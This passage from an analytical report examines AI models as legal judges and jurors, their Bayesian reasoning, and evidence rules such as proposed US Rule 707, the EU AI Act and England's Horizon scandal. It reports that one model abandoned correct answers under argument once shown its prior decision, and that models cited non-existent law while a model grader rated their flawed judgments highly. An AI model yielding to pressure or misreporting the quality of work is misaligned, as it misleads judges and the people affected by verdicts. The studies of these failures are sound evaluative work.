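Suttle and Lillis attribute the order changes to more than ordinary randomness, but their comparison is too favourable to that conclusion for the steadiest models. With no arguments to consider, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher setting gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of the time. Its 11% rate of order changes is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so identical runs could disagree only up to about 6% of the time. Its 18% rate of order changes therefore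 suggests that order mattered.

In a further test, the researchers showed each model its own earlier decision before giving it the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer in 55% of trials at the higher setting, compared with 11% when it was not shown that decision. A judge who argues against an assistant's correct answer could therefore get a wrong one and mistake it for independent support for their own view.

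It is unclear whether the winning arguments were legally stronger. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100, barely more than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the models acting as judges did. Suttle and Lillis also did not compare the models with human judges, so their figures can't show whether a model is easier to sway than a human judge. Newer models have since superseded all the ones they tested.

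### An examination for Polish adjudicators

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its members must pass an examination. The 2025 examination included 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the examination under the same time limits as the human candidates. Unlike the candidates, the models could search legislation and past rulings.

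The official examiners marked the written judgments. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark them, after giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's multiple-choice score is low partly because the system ran out of time. It answered 30 of the 50 questions and got 20 right.

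All three written judgments failed, and the examiners gave each zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. They found that Claude had cited articles that do not exist and contradicted itself, Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal, and GPT-4.1 had relied on irrelevant rulings and invented a legal problem. One comment on GPT-4.1's work was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the examiners had at first thought the texts looked sound.

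GPT-4o gave all three judgments 28 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Its overall marks were within five points of one another, while the examiners' marks differed by 29. If a court had used a second model to check the first, the second could therefore have given a high mark to a judgment that cited non-existent law.

The models did much better at extracting facts. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 98.6% of yes-or-no procedural details, such as whether the appellant had sent a copy of the appeal to the other side. This supports using a model to find details in a file, where a person can check each one, but it doesn't show that the model's legal reasoning from those details is reliable.

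Each model wrote only one judgment, so the gap between 37 and 30 means little. The researchers' search system may also have caused some of the errors. The three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their marks are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

### A firearms expert before 5,600 simulated jurors

None of these tests required a model to judge the quality of an expert's evidence. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) came closer by repeating an earlier firearms experiment with GPT-4o in place of mock jurors. The expert's conclusion appeared in seven wordings, from "inconclusive" to a definite identification, with or without cross-examination. In half the runs, GPT-4o also received the 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which found that firearm comparison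 lacked an adequate scientific foundation.

Running each combination 200 times produced 5,600 responses. GPT-4o returned a guilty verdict in 9.4% of them. Cross-examination lowered the model's estimates of guilt, although it had not appeared to change the verdicts of human mock jurors. Adding the 2016 report lowered the estimates further whenever the expert declared a match.

Pompedda and colleagues see advantages over human jurors in these results. NYU Shanghai goes further in *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts*, claiming that AI systems "can substantially improve the evaluation of forensic evidence". The experiment can't support that claim, because nobody knew whether the defendant's gun had fired the bullet. A lower conviction rate doesn't show greater accuracy, since a program that always answered "not guilty" would have had the lowest rate.

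The effect of the 2016 report has the same weakness as jury instructions that make people distrust strong and weak evidence alike. To find out whether the report made GPT-4o more discerning, researchers would need to test it with bullets from known guns and a mix of right and wrong conclusions from examiners. The 5,600 responses also all came from one model, so they give a precise picture of that model but are not equivalent to answers from 5,600 people.

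In October 2025 the University of North Carolina held a mock trial with three chatbots as jurors. It was a demonstration, and a single trial can't measure how reliable such jurors are. Even if the case had a known right answer and all three chatbots reached it, that wouldn't show they were reliable, because three jurors who were each right only 70% of the time, independently of one another, would all be right in about one trial out of three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

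### Probabilities and likelihood ratios

To weigh a laboratory's likelihood ratio (LR), a model has to combine it correctly with the other evidence. General tests of this skill from 2026 had discouraging results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs with what Bayes' rule requires, and found that they generally violated the rule.

*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave evidence in stages to seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger models estimated an unknown quantity better, and their estimates occasionally matched the Bayesian answer. But better estimates did not reliably lead to better predictions, so a sound intermediate step did not guarantee a sound conclusion. Models of this size are small by current standards.

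Another experiment found extreme overconfidence in language models. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability of a piece of information if a person was a pilot, and its probability if the person was a flight attendant. The models usually put the second probability at zero, which made the likelihood ratio infinite in more than 90% of their answers, compared with about 24% of people's answers.

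If an LR is infinite, no other evidence can change the conclusion. Prior odds of 1 to 9 and an LR of 9 give a probability of 50%, but an infinite LR gives 100%, however strong the alibi. TrueAllele's minimum LR guards against the opposite error, an LR of zero. The two language models are old and the question had nothing to do with forensic science, but a model that made the same mistake with a fingerprint would treat a false match as impossible.

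Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (2026), deals directly with forensic LRs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events could have produced the evidence, with a probability attached to each step. One of Keppens's examples concerns a trace on the victim of a violent crime that matches a suspect. It uses these probabilities:

| | Suspect is the attacker | Suspect is not the attacker |
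|---|---|---|
| Suspect had contact with the victim | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Contact left a trace | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A match occurs without a transfer from the suspect | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A match can arise because the suspect left the trace, or by coincidence if he did not. Under the first proposition, the probability that he left it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the second it is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The LR is therefore:

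LR = (0.81 + 0.02 × 0.19) / (0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998) ≈ 37

A useful explanation would show that the chance of a coincidental match makes up about 90% of the LR's denominator. If the real chance were 0.04 instead of 0.02, the LR would fall from 37 to about 19. Calling the result only "moderate support" would hide how much it depends on that one figure.

Keppens asked GPT-5.4 to explain such LRs under three conditions. The model received the network alone, the network with probabilities and an LR that another program had calculated, or all of that plus information on how each part of the network affected the result. The design reflects his view that language models are good at wording explanations but unsuitable for calculating or checking the probabilities by themselves. His study qualitatively examines selected examples, so it can't supply an error rate.

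None of these experiments measured whether a model's probabilities of guilt are calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten defendants given a 90% probability are guilty. Verdicts are a poor standard for checking this because juries make mistakes. Researchers could start with a narrower question, such as whose DNA is in a sample, and use case files built around samples whose source is known.

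Testers can detect some errors without knowing the correct answer. For example, they could give a model the laboratory's DNA result for the door handle of the burgled house, then add the detective's memo, which only repeats that result. If the model's probability that Mr A contributed to the DNA rises, the model has counted the same evidence twice.

### One model in every court

Consistency is one of the main attractions of a machine judge, since two defendants facing the same evidence should not get different verdicts because one judge is stricter. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) concludes that models may decide more consistently than people but can still be biased.

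Consistency is valuable only if the decisions are sound. When judges make mistakes independently, they can correct one another. If each of three judges has a 10% chance of getting a case wrong, the chance that a majority does is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3%

Three copies of one model that share the same fault would still be wrong 10% of the time. An appeal court that used the same model as the trial court might repeat the trial court's mistake and treat the agreement as confirmation. A different company's model would help only if it made different errors. In the Polish examination, GPT-4o overlooked serious faults in the work of all three models, two of which came from other developers.

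A shared error also repeatedly affects the same kind of defendant. If a model misread one laboratory's report format and treated every LR below 1 as support for the prosecution, everyone with an exculpatory result from that laboratory would be at risk. With many human judges, some would probably read the report correctly, and the conflicting decisions would give lawyers a reason to investigate.

A good reply to this objection is that people can correct a shared error everywhere at once. Laboratories could find and recalculate the cases affected by STRmix's Queensland fault because they knew what triggered it. That would be much harder with a language model, since nobody may know which phrase in a file caused the mistake, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that made it. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished their experiments.

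A uniform judge would also be easier to rehearse against. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) presents a set of simulated jurors that lawyers could use to test and revise their trial strategies. If the court used a known model, a well-funded party could gain an advantage over the other side by testing hundreds of versions of a submission on that model and filing the one that won most often.

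## Proposed rules for machine-generated evidence

Rules of evidence determine whether a judge or jury may consider a program's output. These rules are mostly designed for conclusions reached by people, and lawmakers in several countries are debating how to handle conclusions produced by machines.

To compare their answers, suppose a technician at a DNA laboratory loads a data file into a probabilistic genotyping program, enters two as the number of contributors and prints a report. The report gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of a million in favor of the defendant being a contributor. She can describe what she clicked, but she can't explain the statistical model, say which samples the laboratory tested it on or defend the choice of two contributors. The prosecution wants to introduce the report through her testimony alone.

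### Two standards for the same number

If the prosecution called an expert who relied on the report, federal Rule 702 would apply, and the judge could admit the opinion only after finding it more likely than not that the method was reliable. The technician offers no opinion, so the prosecution may have to satisfy only Rule 901, on authentication, which requires evidence that an item is what the party says it is. One of the rule's examples, Rule 901(b)(9), is evidence showing that a process "produces an accurate result", but the judge has to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find that it does.

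Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the program is reliable for this kind of sample, but accepts that a reasonable juror could be more confident. The judge must exclude the likelihood ratio under Rule 702, but the jury may hear it under Rule 901.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, cites *United States v. Gafford* (2025) as an example of how little foundation may be enough. A woman named Karen, whose mail had gone missing, posted an Apple AirTag tracker to her brother as a test, and it arrived. She then posted it to her own home and tracked it to Gafford's address. Gafford argued that she couldn't say how the device worked. A federal appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient foundation under Rule 901(b)(9).

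One successful trial is weak evidence that a device is reliable, since a device that failed half the time would pass it half the time. Even the committee's memo calls the AirTag a GPS tracker, although the tag has no GPS receiver and relies on nearby Apple devices to report its location.

Authentication can keep evidence out when a judge applies it strictly. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. Defence experts said someone had modified the data and probably used AI to create the spreadsheets. The prosecution had only a certificate stating that the files came from a European storage medium, and the judge wanted more evidence of accuracy. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, thinks it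 risky to rely on such rulings, because authentication is not really about reliability.

Another existing rule, Rule 701, stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge. It would prevent the technician from vouching for the LR, but it might not prevent her from identifying the printout and letting the jury read it.

### What proposed Rule 707 requires

The judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness. The party would then have to show that the output:

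1. will help the judge or jury;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", for which the draft note gave examples such as a thermometer and an electronic scale.

The judge would hold a pretrial hearing on the technician's report, and the prosecution would have to prove its reliability by the same standard that applies to expert testimony. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether a system's training data represent the relevant population, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. The second question is the right one to ask about a DNA program, because good results on easy mixtures do not mean it will do well on difficult ones.

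The note also says that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not proved the method reliable. The party may overcome this by showing how the machine was trained and by producing validation studies with a low error rate. This compromise is sensible because a well-tested system can deserve more trust than an untested one with a persuasive explanation. The note is less sound on why the results can't be explained. The usual reason is that training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings, and nobody can read a line of reasoning from them, whereas the note attributes the problem to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves.

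An error rate is also an awkward test for a program that reports likelihood ratios (LRs), because a program whose LRs are rarely on the wrong side of 1 could still overstate its large LRs a thousandfold. For the technician's report, the judge should ask for calibration results that cover LRs of a million or more.

The advisory committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) also advises judges to consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can contain errors, because a lawyer can cross-examine an expert but not a printout. The proposed instruction added that jurors should not assume such evidence is reliable, or unreliable, simply because a machine produced it. A later draft dropped "or unreliable". The original wording was probably better, because research suggests that some instructions make jurors more sceptical without making them better at telling strong evidence from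 weak.

Under the published text, the prosecution could satisfy the judge at the hearing and still call only the technician at trial. The defence could then call its own expert, but it would have no prosecution witness to question about the two contributors.

Rule 707 also would not have applied to some of the worst evidence in recent cases. New York's laboratory presented FST results through its own analysts, and Cybercheck's founder testified about his product. Lawyers in those cases could already ask for a reliability hearing. The rule would help only if a party tried to avoid such a hearing by offering the evidence without an expert witness. It would bind only federal courts, although many states model their rules on the federal ones.

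### The comments and the reporter's replies

Capra's April 2026 memo counts 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. (With one long comment that hardly discussed the rule, these add up to 58.)

Roughly half the comments supported some version of the rule, though most of those asked for revisions. Of the comments that addressed timing, 24 said a rule was needed now and 12 said it was premature. These final counts don't support the claim by the US Department of Justice (DOJ), which opposed the rule, that the response had "overwhelmingly favored additional study and discussion". The DOJ made that claim shortly before the comment period closed.

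Opponents reasonably pointed to a shortage of examples. One hearing witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But a search limited to generative AI would miss facial recognition and other analytical tools, and reported decisions exclude most cases that end in guilty pleas. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that police officers and case agents were already introducing output from systems they could not explain. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports warnings from civil and criminal litigators that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

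Capra replied that even a revised rule sent out for comment in August 2026 could not take effect until December 2028, so waiting for a large number of bad cases would mean years without a remedy.

DOJ also argued that existing rules were enough, citing authentication and Rule 611, which lets judges control how parties present evidence. Others relied on Rule 403, which lets judges exclude unfairly prejudicial or confusing evidence. Capra had strong answers on both Rule 403 and Rule 611. When courts measure the value of evidence under Rule 403, they usually assume the jury will believe it. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), for example, an appeals court held that a trial judge was wrong to exclude a birth certificate as untrustworthy. Capra had also once catalogued 25 ways courts used Rule 611, and excluding unreliable evidence was not among them.

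DOJ's most interesting argument was that Rule 707 would have no effect, because Rule 702 already governs any conclusion that requires an expert and Rule 707 doesn't apply to the rest. This would be right if every judge refused to admit the technician's printout without an expert, but the rule was proposed because some judges might admit it. Capra accepted that parties would seldom use the new rule and compared it to "a road sign that says 'Go Back.'"

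Many opponents mistakenly feared that Rule 707 would allow AI evidence to be admitted without an expert. Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules documents record Capra's answer that this is already possible, and that the rule would subject such evidence to a reliability test. Still, some judges might misread the restriction as permission, as so many lawyers did.

The other main objections led to changes in the text:

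| Objection | Capra's reply | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-generated" could cover emails, faxes and security footage | The rule covers only conclusions that would require an expert if a person gave them | Refers to "artificial intelligence" instead |
| "Simple scientific instruments" is vague | The exception was probably unnecessary | Drops it, and exempts facts that a judge can accept as beyond reasonable dispute |
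| The other side might learn of the evidence too late | The rule itself should deal with this | Requires reasonable notice |
| AI needs its own reliability standards | One tool would then face different tests depending on whether an expert testified | Keeps Rule 702's standards but writes them out |
| Only an expert can show that a system is reliable | That is usually true now, but may not always be | Offers three versions for the committee to choose from |

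Phone data show why the first objection is partly right. DOJ noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question has let ordinary witnesses introduce data extracted from phones with Cellebrite's software, and it feared that Rule 707 would disrupt this practice. Owens and Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, distinguished two uses of the software. Copying a phone's messages requires no expert conclusion. But software that analyses the messages to identify the owner's key contacts draws an inference, and a party should have to show that it does so reliably.

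The committee did not try to settle disputes over source code. Capra noted that courts were already handling trade-secret claims, and he favoured disclosure under protective orders, as the appeals court ordered for TrueAllele. But under the revised note, judges should consider whether independent evaluators can get access to the system, and whether it keeps records that allow its output to be reproduced or audited. Cybercheck would have had great difficulty with these questions because it had discarded the data behind its reports.

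### The revised rule and the delay

Capra prepared three new versions of Rule 707. The first required an expert to establish reliability at the hearing. The second ordinarily required one but allowed other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert whom the other side could cross-examine at trial, which would have given the rule almost the same effect as Rule 702.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee preferred the second version but decided not to send it out for comment. Members wanted technology experts and practising lawyers to examine it first, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, described the public comments as mixed but helpful.

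Under the exception for other proof, the prosecutor in the technician's case could offer published validation studies instead of an expert, and DNA programs have plenty of them. But these studies can't reveal a problem with the particular sample. In *Ortiz*, for example, the analyst testified that she could not rule out a sixth contributor, and no witness would have been there to say this if the prosecution had offered only studies.

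The new definition creates a larger difficulty. It covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set, and an LR is not clearly any of these. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the revised rule doesn't apply to the technician's printout, although the published version almost certainly did. The Federal Judicial Center's description of the random-walk method as a type of machine learning would help the defence answer that argument, but it would not settle what the definition means.

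Capra told the committee that replacing "machine-generated" with a term like "machine opinions" would not affect the rule's reach, and he favoured a narrower term partly because of "the politics of rulemaking". The committee's choice of term could, however, affect whether the rule covered DNA software. Roth warned that "artificial intelligence" might leave out conventional programs, such as those that calculate blood alcohol.

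The committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). It planned to hear from experts on Rule 707 and on a companion draft rule about deepfakes, which are recordings or other items fabricated with AI. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which had opposed the published version of Rule 707, describes the meeting's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether either rule was necessary.

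*Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) links the May delay to a survey in which only 15 of the 931 judges who responded had dealt with a deepfake challenge. That is a reason to delay rules on deepfakes, but the survey did not measure how often parties offer a program's conclusions without an expert.

By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. If the committee revives Rule 707 and publishes it in August 2027, the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest under the usual timetable.

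### Computer conclusions and machine hearsay

Roth would apply the rule to computer-generated conclusions, where a program did analytical work that would otherwise need an expert. This category is narrower than "machine-generated evidence", which also covers emails and security videos, where the computer draws no conclusion. It is broader than "artificial intelligence" because it includes programs that follow equations somebody wrote as well as programs that learned from data.

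The technician's likelihood ratio clearly qualifies under Roth's wording, which therefore fits DNA software best. In November 2025, the committee rejected the term "computer-generated" because it thought the term would not clarify the rule's scope. That criticism is weaker for the phrase "computer-generated conclusions." Courts would still have to decide borderline cases, such as a phone extraction that also sorts messages by importance.

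Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, proposes treating statements by AI as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that it is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Federal rules define the maker of a statement as a person, so courts generally hold that a machine's own output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), for instance, an appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay.

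If a court treated the technician's LR as hearsay, the prosecution would need an exception to admit it. The exception for routine business records might not help, because courts are wary of records that a laboratory prepares for a trial. A broader exception admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, but the judge would then again have to ask whether the program is reliable. The prosecution's simplest course would be to call an expert, who may rely on hearsay that others in the field reasonably use, and Rule 702 would then apply.

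According to Furman, the committee did not take this path because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because the hearsay rule also restricts the statements of dead witnesses, who cannot be cross-examined either. A better objection is that the many exceptions to the hearsay rule developed around the ways people lie, forget and misperceive, so they are a poor guide to whether a program can handle a four-person DNA mixture.

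The technician's case may also contain real hearsay from a person. If an absent analyst concluded from the chart that it showed two contributors, the report includes that analyst's judgment. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may violate a defendant's right to confront witnesses when their expert passes on an absent analyst's statements. Lower courts disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. In a criminal case, the ruling could require the prosecution to call the analyst to testify, even if no new rule on AI takes effect.

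Three lawyers, Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave, suggested a stricter alternative that would never let AI output replace expert testimony. An expert could rely on the output after showing that the system was reliable for the task. But their draft would also admit AI output as "ordinary fact evidence", and Roth objected that this exception could undo the ban. A prosecutor might describe the likelihood ratio as merely a fact about what the program printed.

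### The European Union's duties on makers and users

The EU's AI Act leaves admissibility to national law and regulates the tools themselves. It classes two relevant uses as high-risk. The first is evaluating the reliability of evidence for police or prosecutors during a criminal investigation or prosecution. The second is helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts.

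The Act divides the duties between the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life; use suitable training and test data; write technical documentation; build in automatic logs; state the system's accuracy and limits; design it so that people can oversee it; check that it complies before putting it on the market |
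| Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep its logs for at least six months |

Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems. The oversight provisions explicitly require providers to help users stay aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here.

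It is uncertain whether the Act would cover the technician's program. Calculating an LR is not quite the same as evaluating the reliability of evidence. The Act's definition of AI also requires a system that infers how to generate its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program like STRmix uses a model that people specified, but it infers the weights of possible genotypes from the data.

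If the Act applies, the defence could use the logs and the documented limits to check whether the laboratory had tested mixtures like the one in the case. But logs kept for only six months would be no use to a defendant like Paul Caneiro, who waited three years for a ruling on the software in his case. The provider also normally carries out the compliance check for these uses itself, much as New York's laboratory did with FST.

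The Act is a better fit for language models that assess case files or advise judges, though it has a possible loophole. A system on the high-risk list can avoid that classification if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A company might claim that a summary is only preparatory, even though a summary that changes "moderate support" to "strongly links" influences whoever reads it.

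A breach can lead to a large fine, but the Act doesn't require criminal courts to exclude the output. A judge in a member state could still admit the technician's likelihood ratio under national rules, even if the laboratory had ignored the instructions for use.

### England's presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which is almost the opposite of proposed Rule 707's starting position. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was burdensome and served little purpose.

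The presumption helped the Post Office prosecute sub-postmasters, who ran its branches. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the company that became Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often treated it as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases connected with Horizon, and the Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions.

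Prosecutors did not have to start by proving that Horizon was reliable. A sub-postmaster had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon before her trial. The court refused to halt the case. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

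In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The presumption was only one cause of these convictions; the Court of Appeal condemned the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's problems and to disclose what it knew. But a rule requiring prosecutors to prove reliability first would have made those failures harder to hide.

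The presumption is persuasive because computers usually work, but prosecutors pick cases in which the computer has reported something unusual, and a fault is more likely in those. Suppose that in a given year theft causes a shortfall at 0.5% of branches, and a software fault causes a false shortfall at another 0.5%. Horizon's accounts would be right for 99.5% of branches, yet half of the sub-postmasters with a reported shortfall would be innocent.

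The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It asked how a new rule could cover specialised software without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and digital photograph. The American committee had faced the same problem of scope. The call closed that April without a change in the law. Lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, have suggested a compromise in which the party relying on a computer would first disclose its known faults, error logs and security records, so that the other side would have this information before it had to challenge the system.

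An English prosecutor would probably need more than the technician, because courts there expect an expert to interpret DNA evidence and a statutory code requires forensic laboratories to validate their methods. The presumption covers whether the computer worked properly, not whether its statistical model suits a particular mixture. The presumption would matter if the program had a coding fault. A defendant could check the program's version number against a published list of faults, like the one STRmix's developers maintain, and ask the prosecution to prove that a listed fault had not affected the result. If the program contained an undisclosed step like FST's, the defendant would have no evidence of a problem, and the court would presume that the program had worked.
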